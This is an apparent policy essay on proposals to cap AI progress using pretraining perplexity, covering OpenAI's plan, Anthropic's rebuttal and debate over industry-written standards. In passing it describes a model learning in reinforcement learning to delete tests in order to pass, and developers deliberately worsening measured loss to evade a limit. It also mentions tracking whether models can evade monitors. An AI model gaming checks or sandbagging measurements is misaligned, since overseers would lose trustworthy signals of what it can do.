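OpenAI planned to start without waiting for any of these institutions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, promised that the company would work with other developers on industry standards "with or without government support". He wanted the standards to complement binding laws and to start with monitoring models inside the companies.

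The most concrete attempt so far came on 22 November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a common measure of how advanced a model is. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman connected the idea to a promise developers had made in the White House Accords to establish standards and best practices for safety.

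Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly the model is surprised by text it hasn't seen:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(correct token, given the text before it)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss, and lower values are better.

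Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four correct tokens in a text. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.61, so the log-perplexity is 4.61 ÷ 4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, would have a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of 1.9.

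*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

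Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

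Perplexity is attractive because it might warn of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, regardless of how much of the development work AI has taken over. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also observes that perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

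On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included perplexity in *People must remain in control of the future*, a broader plan to set limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the safety check, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

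There may be little time to decide who should set frontier standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company tested on its own unpublished code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the new one, which is shorter than ISO's default consultation and voting periods. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI took the measurements may explain part of the change. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

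### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't register what a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

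| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss can be used to estimate the least a model can do, but not the most.

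A limit could still slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight reasoning models whose perplexity stayed the same improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, so a limit might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit led their developers to put everything into later training.

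Kaplan's second objection is that the limit would be easy to game. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss got worse but the finished model did not. For example, it might leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The model would do badly on OpenAI's test code when measured, but write good software a few months afterwards. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary English poorly, but that would not make anyone safer.

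MLCommons hides its prompts because developers usually want to inflate their benchmark scores. Under a perplexity limit, developers would want to score badly, and hiding the test data would offer less protection. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, even though deliberate sabotage would be easy. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules.

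Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. For example, if a coding exercise rewards a model for passing a test, and the model can pass by deleting the test, it learns to delete tests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

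The number itself also has problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 9.1, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 0.70. Under a careless rule, the first would count as a GPT-4 and the second as a model on the edge of "transformative capabilities". Staff at OpenAI replied that the adjustment isn't difficult. They are right, because a developer can divide by the number of characters instead. But Anthropic and OpenAI also use different test data, so for now outsiders can compare only the shapes of their curves.

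*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate model can have a higher perplexity. Suppose two models each choose between two words ten times. One is right eight times and always 60 per cent confident, which gives a perplexity of 1.8. The other is right nine times and always 99.9 per cent confident, but its perplexity is 2.0 because it was almost certain of its one wrong answer.

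Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's abilities after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover more of the danger, but they are harder to measure, and outsiders can't reproduce scores on an internal index. Faisal connects the plan to Amodei's proposal that developers wait a set number of days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

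Legislators can also choose a poor measure. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, so the law doesn't cover these models if Anthropic's count includes all the training that the law counts.

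### Should the regulated companies write the rules?

Kaplan replied to Pachocki within 12 days, far less time than ISO allows for its first vote on a project, and outside researchers published two careful analyses in between. The debate depended on figures that only the companies had. Pachocki admitted that publishing them would help OpenAI's competitors, and no committee could have forced the company to publish them.

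This is the best evidence for the view, held by OpenAI in particular, that developers should lead in setting standards because they have the knowledge and can act quickly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares standards agreed among the leading developers with building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. Building codes differ in that local governments turn them into law and inspectors can keep a building closed.

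The 12 days did not produce a standard, and the two companies still disagree about what to measure. Neither is a neutral judge. A limit per token would apply to Anthropic's models sooner than it should, and any limit on pretraining would favor whichever company depended on pretraining least. Kaplan's objections are good, but Anthropic would have had a reason to look for objections regardless of their merit.

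Critics of company-led standards fear that companies would choose rules that suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that, under OpenAI's blueprint, the testing centre would develop its methods with the firms it tests. Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint about JTC 21. Governor Newsom's administration now wants California to set the baseline itself. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the G7 countries should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

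Rivals could also suffer. Requiring every developer to have secure test facilities and a large evaluation team would be a small expense for OpenAI but might put a 40-person company out of business. Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the handful of well-resourced companies at the frontier, and that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because those companies largely set their own rules now. The exemption would protect firms only while they stayed small, so a start-up that caught up with the leaders would still have to follow rules the leaders had written.

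Other countries have reason to be wary of Altman's forum in particular. A country that needed American models would have to accept the standards of a US-led body. Altman argues that no single country should dominate AI and that everyone should benefit from it, but his proposal doesn't promise such a country an equal vote.

The companies accept part of the criticism. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that decisions about frontier risks belong to "representative government, not by private companies acting alone" (also quoted by Mowshowitz). Microsoft wants industry experts involved from the start, with governments keeping authority over the requirements and all important decisions. This division is sensible in principle, but officials who can't check what the experts tell them may end up approving whatever the experts suggest.

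Governments could avoid this by doing more of the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Legislators would have to fund the staff, which they have seemed reluctant to do, judging by the American testing centre's budget.

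On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that people from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan at Anthropic. Outside evaluators would get about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams, and would monitor how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

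Embedded assessors would be well placed to enforce a perplexity limit, because they could look through the training records and ask why a company had left out most of the code. A company that invites assessors voluntarily can also ask them to leave, but a law could prevent that. The assessors couldn't decide where the limit should be. A standards body could specify how to calculate perplexity, including the test data and whether to count tokens or characters, and elected governments could then choose the limit.
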